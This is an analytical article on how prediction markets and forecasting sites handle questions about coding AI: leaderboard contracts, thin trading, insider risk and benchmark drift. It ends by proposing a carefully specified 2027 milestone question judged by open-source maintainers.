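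Even the new forecasts are less aggressive than Anthropic's original one. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, a cutoff six months later than Redwood's deadline for judging Anthropic's forecast.

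## What real-money exchanges list about coding AI

Kalshi and Polymarket list very few contracts on milestones such as the superhuman coder. Most of their contracts on coding AI are about which company's model will top a public ranking on a certain date. Anyone can check the result, but it is weak evidence of how much of a developer's work an agent can do.

### Contracts on who leads

The best-documented example is Kalshi's contract on the best coding model at the end of 2026. Under the official terms, Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, a YES share in a company pays $1 if its model has the highest coding average on the benchmark site LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date. Kalshi ignores any later correction by LiveBench. If two companies tie for first place, a share in either pays 50 cents. According to Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding*, a similar contract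 for the end of 2025 gave the full win to the tied company that came first in the alphabet, so Anthropic would have beaten OpenAI if their scores were identical.

*AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an August article in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (商傳媒), describes LiveBench's coding ranking. The coding average combines tasks in which a model writes code with tasks in which it completes code, and LiveBench regularly rewrites the questions so that models can't rely on memorised answers. The description mentions no tasks that involve finding the right files in a large codebase or responding to a reviewer. Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. GPT-5.2 Codex, the older model that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, was only a third of a point further back with 83.62. That small gap probably means that the test no longer separates strong models well, though the newer model may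 be hardly better at coding.

Polymarket runs shorter contracts of the same type, including *Which company has the best Coding AI model end of June?* On Kalshi's monthly contract, "Top Coding AI", Claude traded at 95 cents in June 2026, with a few thousand dollars of volume. The table also includes a year-end price from Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, a web-development price from Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, and a more general Polymarket contract from 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

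| Date in 2026 | What the leader must top | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Coding, end of 2026 (Kalshi) | 62% | 31% | 6% | not known |
| 11 June | Coding, end of June (Polymarket) | 95% | 4.3% | under 1% | $54,595 |
| Mid-August | Web development, end of October (Polymarket) | 56% | not known | not known | $6,200 in a day |
| 27 August | Coding, end of 2026 (Kalshi) | about 60% | not known | not known | not known |
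| 13 October | All abilities, end of October (Polymarket) | 23% | under 1% | 70% | not known |

In June, traders were nearly certain that Anthropic would lead at the end of the month but gave it only about a 60% chance of leading at the end of the year. That difference is useful to someone deciding whether to sign a long contract with one supplier. But the prices concern only how the companies rank, so they could stay the same even if every company's agents became twice as useful.

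Which company leads also depends on the test. In late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led a new benchmark called DeepSWE with 70 per cent, 16 points ahead of its nearest rival, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. DeepSWE is closer to an agent's real work than LiveBench's coding average. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks from 91 open-source codebases, and its hand-written checks test what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it. Two weeks later, traders had Anthropic at 95 per cent in Polymarket's coding contract. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 in between, so it may have taken the lead, but a contract based on DeepSWE could have had a different favourite.

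Politics can also affect how a contract resolves. On 12 June, the day after that 95 per cent price, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 until July. A contract can depend on whether a suspended model keeps its place in a ranking, and trends in coding ability would not help a trader predict that.

### Contracts on a score

Markets on METR's time horizon seem to use only play money. The closest real-money equivalent is a set of Polymarket markets on whether the best coding score at Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) will reach each of several thresholds.

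Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns users' votes between pairs of anonymous models into a score for each one. On the usual scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the models' scores. A lead of 10 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model 51.4 per cent of the time, and a lead of 30 points means 54.3 per cent. The score is therefore relative too. It shows how often people prefer one model's output to another's, without showing whether either output would survive a code review.

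A May 2026 copy of Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Coding Arena Score by June 30?* shows prices of 54 per cent for 1550 points, 59 per cent for 1560 and 24 per cent for 1570. The first two are inconsistent, because any model that reaches 1560 must also reach 1550. In theory, buying YES on 1550 and NO on 1560 for a total of $0.95 guarantees a profit. But if the displayed prices are midpoints between buy and sell offers that are far apart, nobody can trade at $0.54 and $0.41, and the profit disappears. Total trading across all the score thresholds was only $7,720.

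### Why the exchanges prefer short contests

Exchanges earn fees when people trade, and people trade most on sport. Asterisk put sport at roughly 90 per cent of Kalshi's volume in early 2026, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at over 80 per cent of Polymarket's. In late 2025, The Information put sport alone at two-thirds of Kalshi's trading and 40 per cent of Polymarket's. The investment firm Paradigm's dashboard for 2025 put sport at about 65 per cent across the two exchanges, cryptocurrency and politics at about 12 per cent each, and science and technology at about 1.2 per cent. The estimates cover different periods and count different things, but AI is a tiny part of trading in all of them.

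Asterisk counted $25 million in volume on questions about which lab will have the top model on a given date. People traded more than eleven times as much, $288 million, on a possible US government shutdown.

A monthly ranking attracts people who trade for fun because, like a sports league, it has well-known competitors and a final table, and the exchange can run it again next month. Professionals follow to win money from these traders, since every dollar one trader wins comes from another. Few professionals would bother with a technical question on which they could trade only with each other. A question like "Will agents be able to maintain a large codebase unaided by 2029?" has none of a league's attractions, and someone would also have to judge the answer.

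Exchanges have extended sports-style betting to narrow questions about coding AI. Polymarket had a contract on which lab would be second-best for web development at the end of August. According to Orrery's *Will Tencent be the second-best Code Arena*, Tencent's chance was 1 per cent, and people had traded $17 on it in 24 hours.

In Asterisk, Dan Schwarz judged the AI contracts too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. He criticised Kalshi's weekly contracts for covering too short a period and for relying on Arena's votes instead of objective task scores. Schwarz runs a company that sells AI-made forecasts, so he gains if readers lose faith in markets. His criticism still seems right, although a buyer might learn something from the gap between the June and year-end prices.

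### The cost of tied-up money

Another disadvantage of long contracts is that they lock up a trader's money until they resolve. Suppose a contract with a year to run trades at 0.90, and a trader knows the true chance is 0.95. Each YES share costs 90 cents and is worth 95 cents on average, a return of 5.6 per cent. If cash earns 4 per cent, the same 90 cents would earn 3.6 cents without any risk. By correcting a five-point error, the trader therefore makes an average of only 1.4 cents a share more than by holding cash, and has a one-in-twenty chance of losing all 90 cents.

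If the contract had only a month to run, it would still return 5.6 per cent, but cash would earn just 0.3 per cent in that time. This is why traders correct small pricing errors in short contracts but not in long ones.

The interest a trader gives up while waiting for a contract to settle depends on the price. At 0.50, a trader who exploits a five-point error earns 5 cents a share over a year, or 10 per cent, which leaves 3 cents after subtracting that interest. Waiting deters traders most when a very unlikely outcome is slightly overpriced, because betting against it means paying nearly a dollar for each NO share. If something is impossible and YES costs 4 cents, a trader pays 96 cents for NO and earns 4.2 per cent in a year, hardly more than on cash. A one-year contract can therefore trade at a few cents even when the outcome has no real chance. In Kalshi's year-end coding contract, about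 two of Google's six points in June could have been the cost of waiting.

The June contract on Polymarket is the opposite case. More than half of its volume was on six companies each priced at about 1 per cent or less, including Microsoft and Moonshot. Some of those trades were probably bets against these companies. A share bought for 99 cents pays $1 if the bet wins, a return of about 1 per cent in under three weeks, which is a higher rate than savings accounts pay.

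An exchange can remove the cost by paying interest on open positions, but interest can't explain the largest disagreement about Kalshi's contract. In late August, Anthropic's shares cost nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight people 商傳媒 describes as experts gave the company a median chance of 35.0 per cent and OpenAI 36.7. A trader who believed the panel could have bought NO at about 40 cents for an expected payout of 65 cents four months later, a return of more than 60 per cent. Most of the panel thought OpenAI might still release a new Codex coding model, which could take the lead. Traders seem to have put more weight on Anthropic's two-point lead.

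The panel also gave a 9.5 per cent chance that a company Kalshi had not listed would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing on YES. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, could be that company, as it was fifth in the ranking with a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In June, the prices of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contracts had added up to 99 per cent, which left almost no probability for any other company.

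### Thin trading

The longer score contracts had hardly any traders. According to Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score by December 31*, 29 people had made 79 trades by 12 June on whether a model would reach a score of 1560 by the end of the year. The trades totaled $1,151, or about $15 each.

In a market this small, the price can change without any new information. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1580 Coding Arena Score by December 31* shows a price of 61 cents in late April. The implied chance had jumped from 28 to 59 per cent in one hour, after several hourly falls of 17 to 21 points over the previous days. The page shows no recent trades, so these changes probably came from people adding and cancelling offers, which moves the midpoint even if nobody buys anything.

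Thin markets may also lack anyone who knows the subject. In 2026, Gomez-Cram and colleagues analysed Polymarket's complete transaction history and classed about 3 per cent of accounts as skilled winners, which took more than 30 per cent of all gains. If 29 traders were a random sample of accounts, the chance that none of them was skilled would be 0.97²⁹, or 41 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because skilled traders have little reason to study a contract with so little money at stake.

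Kalshi's early contracts on Covid-19 averaged about $8,000 in volume, which Asterisk considered too low to be credible. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, traders on one of them put the chance of German cases passing a certain level at 3 per cent, and cases then passed it. The volume on Anthropic in Polymarket's June coding contract was similar, at $8,180.

### Which kind of forecast is more accurate

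More trading seems to improve accuracy only in some markets. Asterisk examined 5,703 settled Kalshi and Polymarket questions on subjects it considered potentially useful. Among the roughly one quarter that lasted at least 90 days, higher volume was associated with better accuracy. Among shorter ones, it found no statistically significant relationship. Most of the money is in these shorter contracts, where it has no clear benefit, while year-long questions about AI, which might benefit, attract very little.

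Real-money prices are fairly accurate overall, judging by more than 46,000 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with surveys and forecasts derived from financial markets, and concluded that Kalshi's prices are a valuable benchmark for researchers and policymakers. But their paper is about the economy, which, unlike coding agents, has official statistics that come out on a schedule and thousands of professionals who study each number.

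No one yet knows whether real-money markets forecast more accurately than play-money markets or forecasting sites without trading. Asterisk could not compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus because too few questions appeared on both kinds of site. If one site's Brier score were better by 0.01 on average, and the difference on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.1, the margin of error on the average would be 1.96 × 0.1 / √n, where *n* is the number of independent questions. Reducing that margin to 0.01 would take about 384 questions, and far fewer about coding AI have appeared on both kinds of site.

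For AI, only a few scattered cases compare traders with other forecasters. Manifold's traders were more confident than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts that METR would measure an 80 per cent horizon of three hours in 2026, and they were right, but that was one question and involved no real money. The Kalshi contract does involve real money, and its price can be compared directly with the probabilities stated by the panel of eight. The result on 31 December will be only weak evidence of which is more accurate, since the traders gave 1.7 times the panel's probability to Anthropic leading, and the panel gave 1.6 times the traders' probability to it not leading.

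### Trading on a lab's secrets

Employees of AI companies have information that traders could profit greatly from. In June, OpenAI's shares in the year-end contract cost 31 cents. An employee who had seen an unreleased model beat every score on LiveBench could have expected to roughly triple their stake. Asterisk reports that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, and argues that insiders probably have decisively better information on most short-term questions. Monthly rankings are especially exposed to insider trading because the result can depend on a single release that a company's staff have known about for weeks.

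Some economists welcome insider trading because it makes prices more accurate, which helps a reader who only wants to know which model will lead next month. But outsiders lose money to people they can't hope to beat, and if they stop trading, the insiders have nobody to trade with. In thin markets, insiders can't win much before their own trades move the price, which limits the temptation. Thin trading also makes a sudden jump hard to interpret, because it could come from a leak or from someone betting $200 on a hunch.

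Kalshi bans three groups from trading a contract: employees of the organisation that supplies the result, anyone with important non-public information, and anyone able to influence the outcome. An AI company's staff could fall into the last two, because they may know a model's scores before release and their managers can decide whether to release it before or after a year-end deadline. Solflare's notice on the year-end coding contract mentions the first two groups but not people who can influence the outcome.

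## How to write a coding milestone question that resolves cleanly

Disputes over how a market resolved are rare, but more common where nobody has named a source for the answer. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counted 1,634 disputes among 529,408 markets (0.31 per cent). The rate was 0.15 per cent where a sports official settled the outcome and 1.01 per cent where the contract had no identifiable source. No official measures how useful coding agents are, so anyone writing a question about this has to choose an existing measurement or arrange a new one.

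### The measure and the threshold

The question writer has to say whether "useful" means faster work or more valuable work. In its survey of technical workers, METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The writer also has to define what any percentage measures. Amodei's prediction about 90 per cent of code was hard to settle because he never said whose code he meant or how to count it.

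Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if someone who saw the future could say definitively whether events had met its criteria. Manifold's *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?* fails this test. When traders asked what "most" and "could" meant, the creator proposed that more than half of the people who code for a living would have to be more effective at their jobs if they stopped writing code completely. Even someone who saw the future would struggle to judge that, because it depends on how effective those people would have been if they had worked differently.

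The threshold should leave the answer uncertain for interesting reasons. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, warns that asking when AI could do 100 per cent of jobs may give a very different answer from asking about 99.999 per cent, because a few odd jobs are hard to automate. Metaculus' question about 97.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified had a similar fault, because an agent could reach that score only by passing tests that reject good code.

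Writers rarely choose the same threshold for similar questions. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses true-or-false questions about the future, found that only 16 per cent of closely similar question pairs with numeric thresholds used the same threshold. A threshold ladder avoids choosing a single threshold, but it still needs a rule for a score exactly on a boundary. In AI Digest's 2025 question, as Manifold records it, such a score counted towards the higher band.

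### The agent, its attempts and its budget

A question that names only the benchmark is not specific enough, because an agent's score can depend heavily on which tasks are counted. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's change. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50.

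A model's score also depends on its scaffold. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the one it uses for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a model could score higher afterwards without having changed. A question writer should fix a single scaffold to compare models, or allow any scaffold on public sale to find out what developers can buy.

AI Digest's rules exclude PASS@k, in which an automatic grader picks the best of *k* attempts, because software engineers have no such grader for their own work. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on one attempt would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³), so a threshold means little unless the question limits the number of attempts.

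AI Digest also caps an agent's costs at what people would charge for the same result. Without a cap, a company could reach a milestone by spending far more on each bug than a developer would charge. The 2026 version, on Manifold, explains the calculation. Suppose people would charge $100 to solve the easiest of ten problems, $200 for the next, and so on up to $1,000, and an agent solves six of the ten. Its budget is $2,100 for the six cheapest problems plus $600 (the highest price among those six) for each of the four it failed, or $4,500 in total.

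### The source and the dates

Half of the questions that *CruxBench* classed as unresolvable relied on data that was unstable, inaccessible or not detailed enough. In another 18 per cent, the event or data release fell outside the period the question covered.

A question should name one source, because several sources can give different answers. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) left a market on AI rankings out of its trading experiment because leaderboards can disagree on the same day, so whoever picks the leaderboard decides the result. The question should also say whether it resolves on what the source reports or on what is actually true. Metaculus assumes the latter unless the author stresses otherwise, and its checklist asks for fallback sources when a question is about the truth.

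A question needs separate dates for the end of forecasting, the event and the publication of the result. METR once took eleven weeks to add a model to its chart, so a question that counts only results published by 31 December can miss the best model released that autumn. AI Digest's 2026 rules let the judge include a model released that year but tested later, provided the delay gave it no unfair advantage, such as a scaffold built after the year ended.

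Published figures also change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a score on a test of computer use rose from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after the analysis first appeared. The simplest solution is for the question to use the figure the source shows on a stated date and ignore later corrections.

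### When the benchmark changes

A respected benchmark can lose its credibility within a year. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that other companies replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where the top score was far lower at the time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that models had improved from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months. It estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

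FrontierCode changed even faster. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0, and Epoch AI lists the two versions separately. A question about "the FrontierCode score" would have changed meaning while people were forecasting it.

A workable rule is to use the named version of a benchmark as long as someone publishes results for it. A successor should count only if its makers have run the same agents on both versions, so the judge can compare the scores. Otherwise the question should resolve N/A. AI Digest had to cancel a 2025 question about OpenAI's rating for AI persuasion because OpenAI dropped the category. AI Digest also asked about METR's doubling time without explaining how to compare old and new tasks.

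### The judge

The judge should have no stake in the answer. In Grugett's market, the developer who ran the first trials held more YES shares than anyone else. Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project that, because he decides AI Digest's resolutions, he had committed to staying anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard. Anonymity removes the public credit for a good rank, though he could still want his forecasts to be right.

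Manifold gives creators a lot of leeway. Its moderators may change a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but not one that can be defended, "even if poorly". A creator who profits substantially from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. If a creator disappears and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on a resolution, or the market resolves N/A.

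Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That isn't enough time to test an agent properly, so someone else has to run the test and publish a number that an administrator can look up.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose developers would find an agent useful if it succeeded on 80 per cent of their issues, but not if it succeeded on 60 per cent. A single success is only 1.33 times as likely at the higher rate (0.8 / 0.6), so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should give the higher one a 57 per cent chance. A single failure is stronger evidence, since it is twice as likely at the lower rate (0.4 / 0.2), but it is still far from enough to establish which rate is correct.

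For a test that is wrong about 5 per cent of the time in each direction, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6))² ≈ 54

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5 per cent of a bell curve in one tail. The best pass mark is about 71 per cent, a little above halfway because results vary more for the 60 per cent agent. With that pass mark, rounded up to a whole number of tasks, the exact error rates are:

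| Tasks | Successes needed | Chance that a 60% agent passes | Chance that an 80% agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 71 | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Finer distinctions need much larger tests. By the same formula, telling 80 per cent from 75 takes about 750 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99 per cent reliability would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length. An agent would need about that many successes in a row to show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05.

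These figures assume that tasks are independent. Running 20 tasks six times each does not give 120 independent results, because an agent usually succeeds or fails on all of its runs of a task. Issues from one project also resemble each other. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, ten issues from one project provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 5.3, independent ones. Ten issues from each of 12 projects are then equivalent to about 63 independent issues, enough for the test above.

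### A question for 2027

A question with these safeguards could read as follows.

*Will maintainers accept a coding agent's work on at least 86 of 120 real issues in autumn 2027?*

- **Purpose:** To find out whether developers can give an agent routine issues from a mature project and usually get back work worth merging.
- **Projects:** Before the question opens, a named research organisation commits to paying for the test and lists 12 open-source projects. At least two maintainers of each have agreed to take part.
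- **Issues:** On 1 October 2027, the organisation randomly draws ten issues per project from those fixed in the previous three months. A maintainer must have estimated that each would take someone who knows the code between 30 minutes and four hours.
- **Agent:** The organisation compares agents on public sale that day, using 20 separate practice issues. It then runs only the best one on the 120.
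- **Limits:** The agent gets the original issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It has one attempt, four hours, and a budget of $150 per estimated hour of human work. Looking up the actual fix counts as failure.
- **Review:** A maintainer who did not work on the original fix reviews each change for up to 30 minutes, without being told who wrote it. The change succeeds if the maintainer would merge it as it is or after no more than ten minutes of editing within that time.
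- **Check on reviewers:** The organisation mixes in 60 changes for other issues, five from each project, that the projects have already merged.
- **YES:** Maintainers accept at least 86 of the agent's 120 changes.
- **NO:** They accept 85 or fewer.
- **N/A:** They accept fewer than 45 of the 60 merged changes, or the organisation publishes no result by 31 January 2028. N/A takes priority over YES and NO.
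- **Dates and judges:** Forecasting closes on 30 September 2027, and corrections after 31 January 2028 do not count. Three people named in advance, none of whom may forecast or work for an AI company, settle anything these rules do not cover by majority vote, following the stated purpose.

The separate YES, NO and N/A conditions follow the template in *How to write forecasting questions*, by someone who has made nearly two hundred markets. The range of task lengths is close to that in METR (2025), which tested an agent on 18 issues that had taken maintainers 20 minutes to four hours. A minimum length keeps out trivial repairs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) sampled human fixes that changed only about 17 lines on average.

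Choosing the agent in advance makes a lucky pass less likely. If the organisation ran five agents, each with a true success rate of 60 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 23 per cent.

The check on reviewers is needed because METR's maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of changes that their projects had already merged. An agent as good as the projects' own contributors would have failed a 71 per cent pass mark. The same maintainers rated around 85 per cent of those changes as at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so allowing small edits should make the reviews less dependent on taste. The question has about a 2 per cent chance of being cancelled if reviewers would accept 85 per cent of merged changes in the long run, and about an 80 per cent chance if they would accept only 68 per cent. Strict reviewers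 would also reject more of the agent's work, so cancellation would mostly remove results that would have been NO. Forecasters should allow for this.

The reviews would take up to 90 hours and cost up to $13,500 at the rate METR paid developers in its first trial. That is much less than FrontierCode required, since its maintainers each spent more than 40 hours per task. Recruiting reviewers would be harder. METR contacted maintainers by cold email and ended up with only four. Some reviewers may also remember the original fix and guess which change is the agent's.

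### Precise questions that miss the point

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, whose criteria people can read in different ways, from misaligned questions, whose criteria are clear but miss what the asker cares about. His example of misalignment is a contract on a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the contract resolved NO because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it.

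Kalshi had a similar case with student debt. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* recalls that its rules carefully defined "broad-based" relief but also required a law or an executive order. The government announced the relief by other means, and people who had bet on it lost money. The post argues that when criteria are vague, traders try to predict how the judge will rule instead of what will happen. The commenter replied that every added detail is another chance for the rules to differ from the question people thought they were answering.

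Both are right, and coding milestones have both faults. The best score on SWE-bench Verified is easy to look up, but it partly reflects answers the models memorized. Whether an agent can replace a new graduate is closer to what an employer wants to know, but the resolution of vluzko's market on that question depended on one person's experience with Claude Code.

Some evidence suggests that detail helps where a writer expects trouble. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* found that contracts with clauses about edge cases have a higher risk of dispute, presumably because creators add these clauses when they foresee a problem. Among contracts with such clauses, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. This is only a correlation, and a contract can fail to measure what its writer intended without anyone disputing it.

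The 2027 question would have gaps too, because it would not measure whether developers finish sooner and would leave out private code, discussion with colleagues and any task that takes more than half a day. An agent could meet its criteria and still be unable to do a junior developer's job.

### Comparing the remedies

When a broad question fails the Clairvoyance Test, Metaculus recommends asking several linked questions. Alongside the 2027 question, a writer could ask how many hours agents save in a randomised trial and whether software releases increase. If agents met the 2027 milestone but fell short on the other two measures, readers would learn where the gains were being lost. But forecasters have limited time, and Gil warns that extra questions leave them with less effort for each one.

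An independent panel helps with cases the rules don't cover. If each of three judges is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Judges who share an outlook tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The timing of their selection also matters. Gil describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. The two sides had to find an arbiter to settle what the words meant, and the arbiter was still uncertain after deciding.

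Resolving a question as N/A is fairer than forcing an answer when the measurement breaks down, but forecasters lose the work they put in. Augur, a decentralised prediction market, let traders buy a contract that paid out if a question proved invalid, so its price indicated the risk. Scammers profited from an early version of Augur by deliberately creating invalid questions.

Clarifying the terms publicly is the easiest remedy if it is done early. In December 2025, the creator of a Manifold market about events in 2026 posted dated definitions before the year began. Under one of them, "best coding model" would be judged on difficult tasks the creator encountered, and speed and cost would matter only if they made a model hard to use. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens because people have already forecast under the old terms. Gil suggests closing a flawed question early,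 scoring it under its original terms, and opening a better one alongside it.

Creators can't rely on traders to ask for clarification. One commenter on the post about ambiguity pointed out that a public answer removes the advantage of anyone who guessed it correctly. Another described betting on a guess, asking the creator, then betting again on the reply. This weakens vluzko's argument that traders had almost four years to ask, since those who understood the problem best could profit from keeping quiet. Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its criteria, which gives people a reason to speak up.

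### Where judgement should stay

No set of rules can cover every case, and some useful qualities of code have no automatic test. FrontierCode comes close to writing down a maintainer's judgement in advance. In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The program behaved the same, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. One maintainer could reasonably insist that every line go through the function, while another might merge the change and fix it in a minute.

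The 2027 question leaves such decisions to the maintainers, who would make 180 of them without knowing who wrote the code. One reviewer's odd standard would affect only a few issues, whereas a single judge's standard decides a whole market. The merged changes would show if the whole group of reviewers was too strict.

Markets that depend on one person's opinion can still be worth running if the title makes that clear. On Manifold's *Share markets you think were exceptionally well-run*, one user praised creators who write "will I think" instead of "will an LLM be able to". If vluzko had asked "Will I think an AI is as good as a new graduate?", AdamK could have disagreed with the answer but would have had little reason to dispute the resolution.
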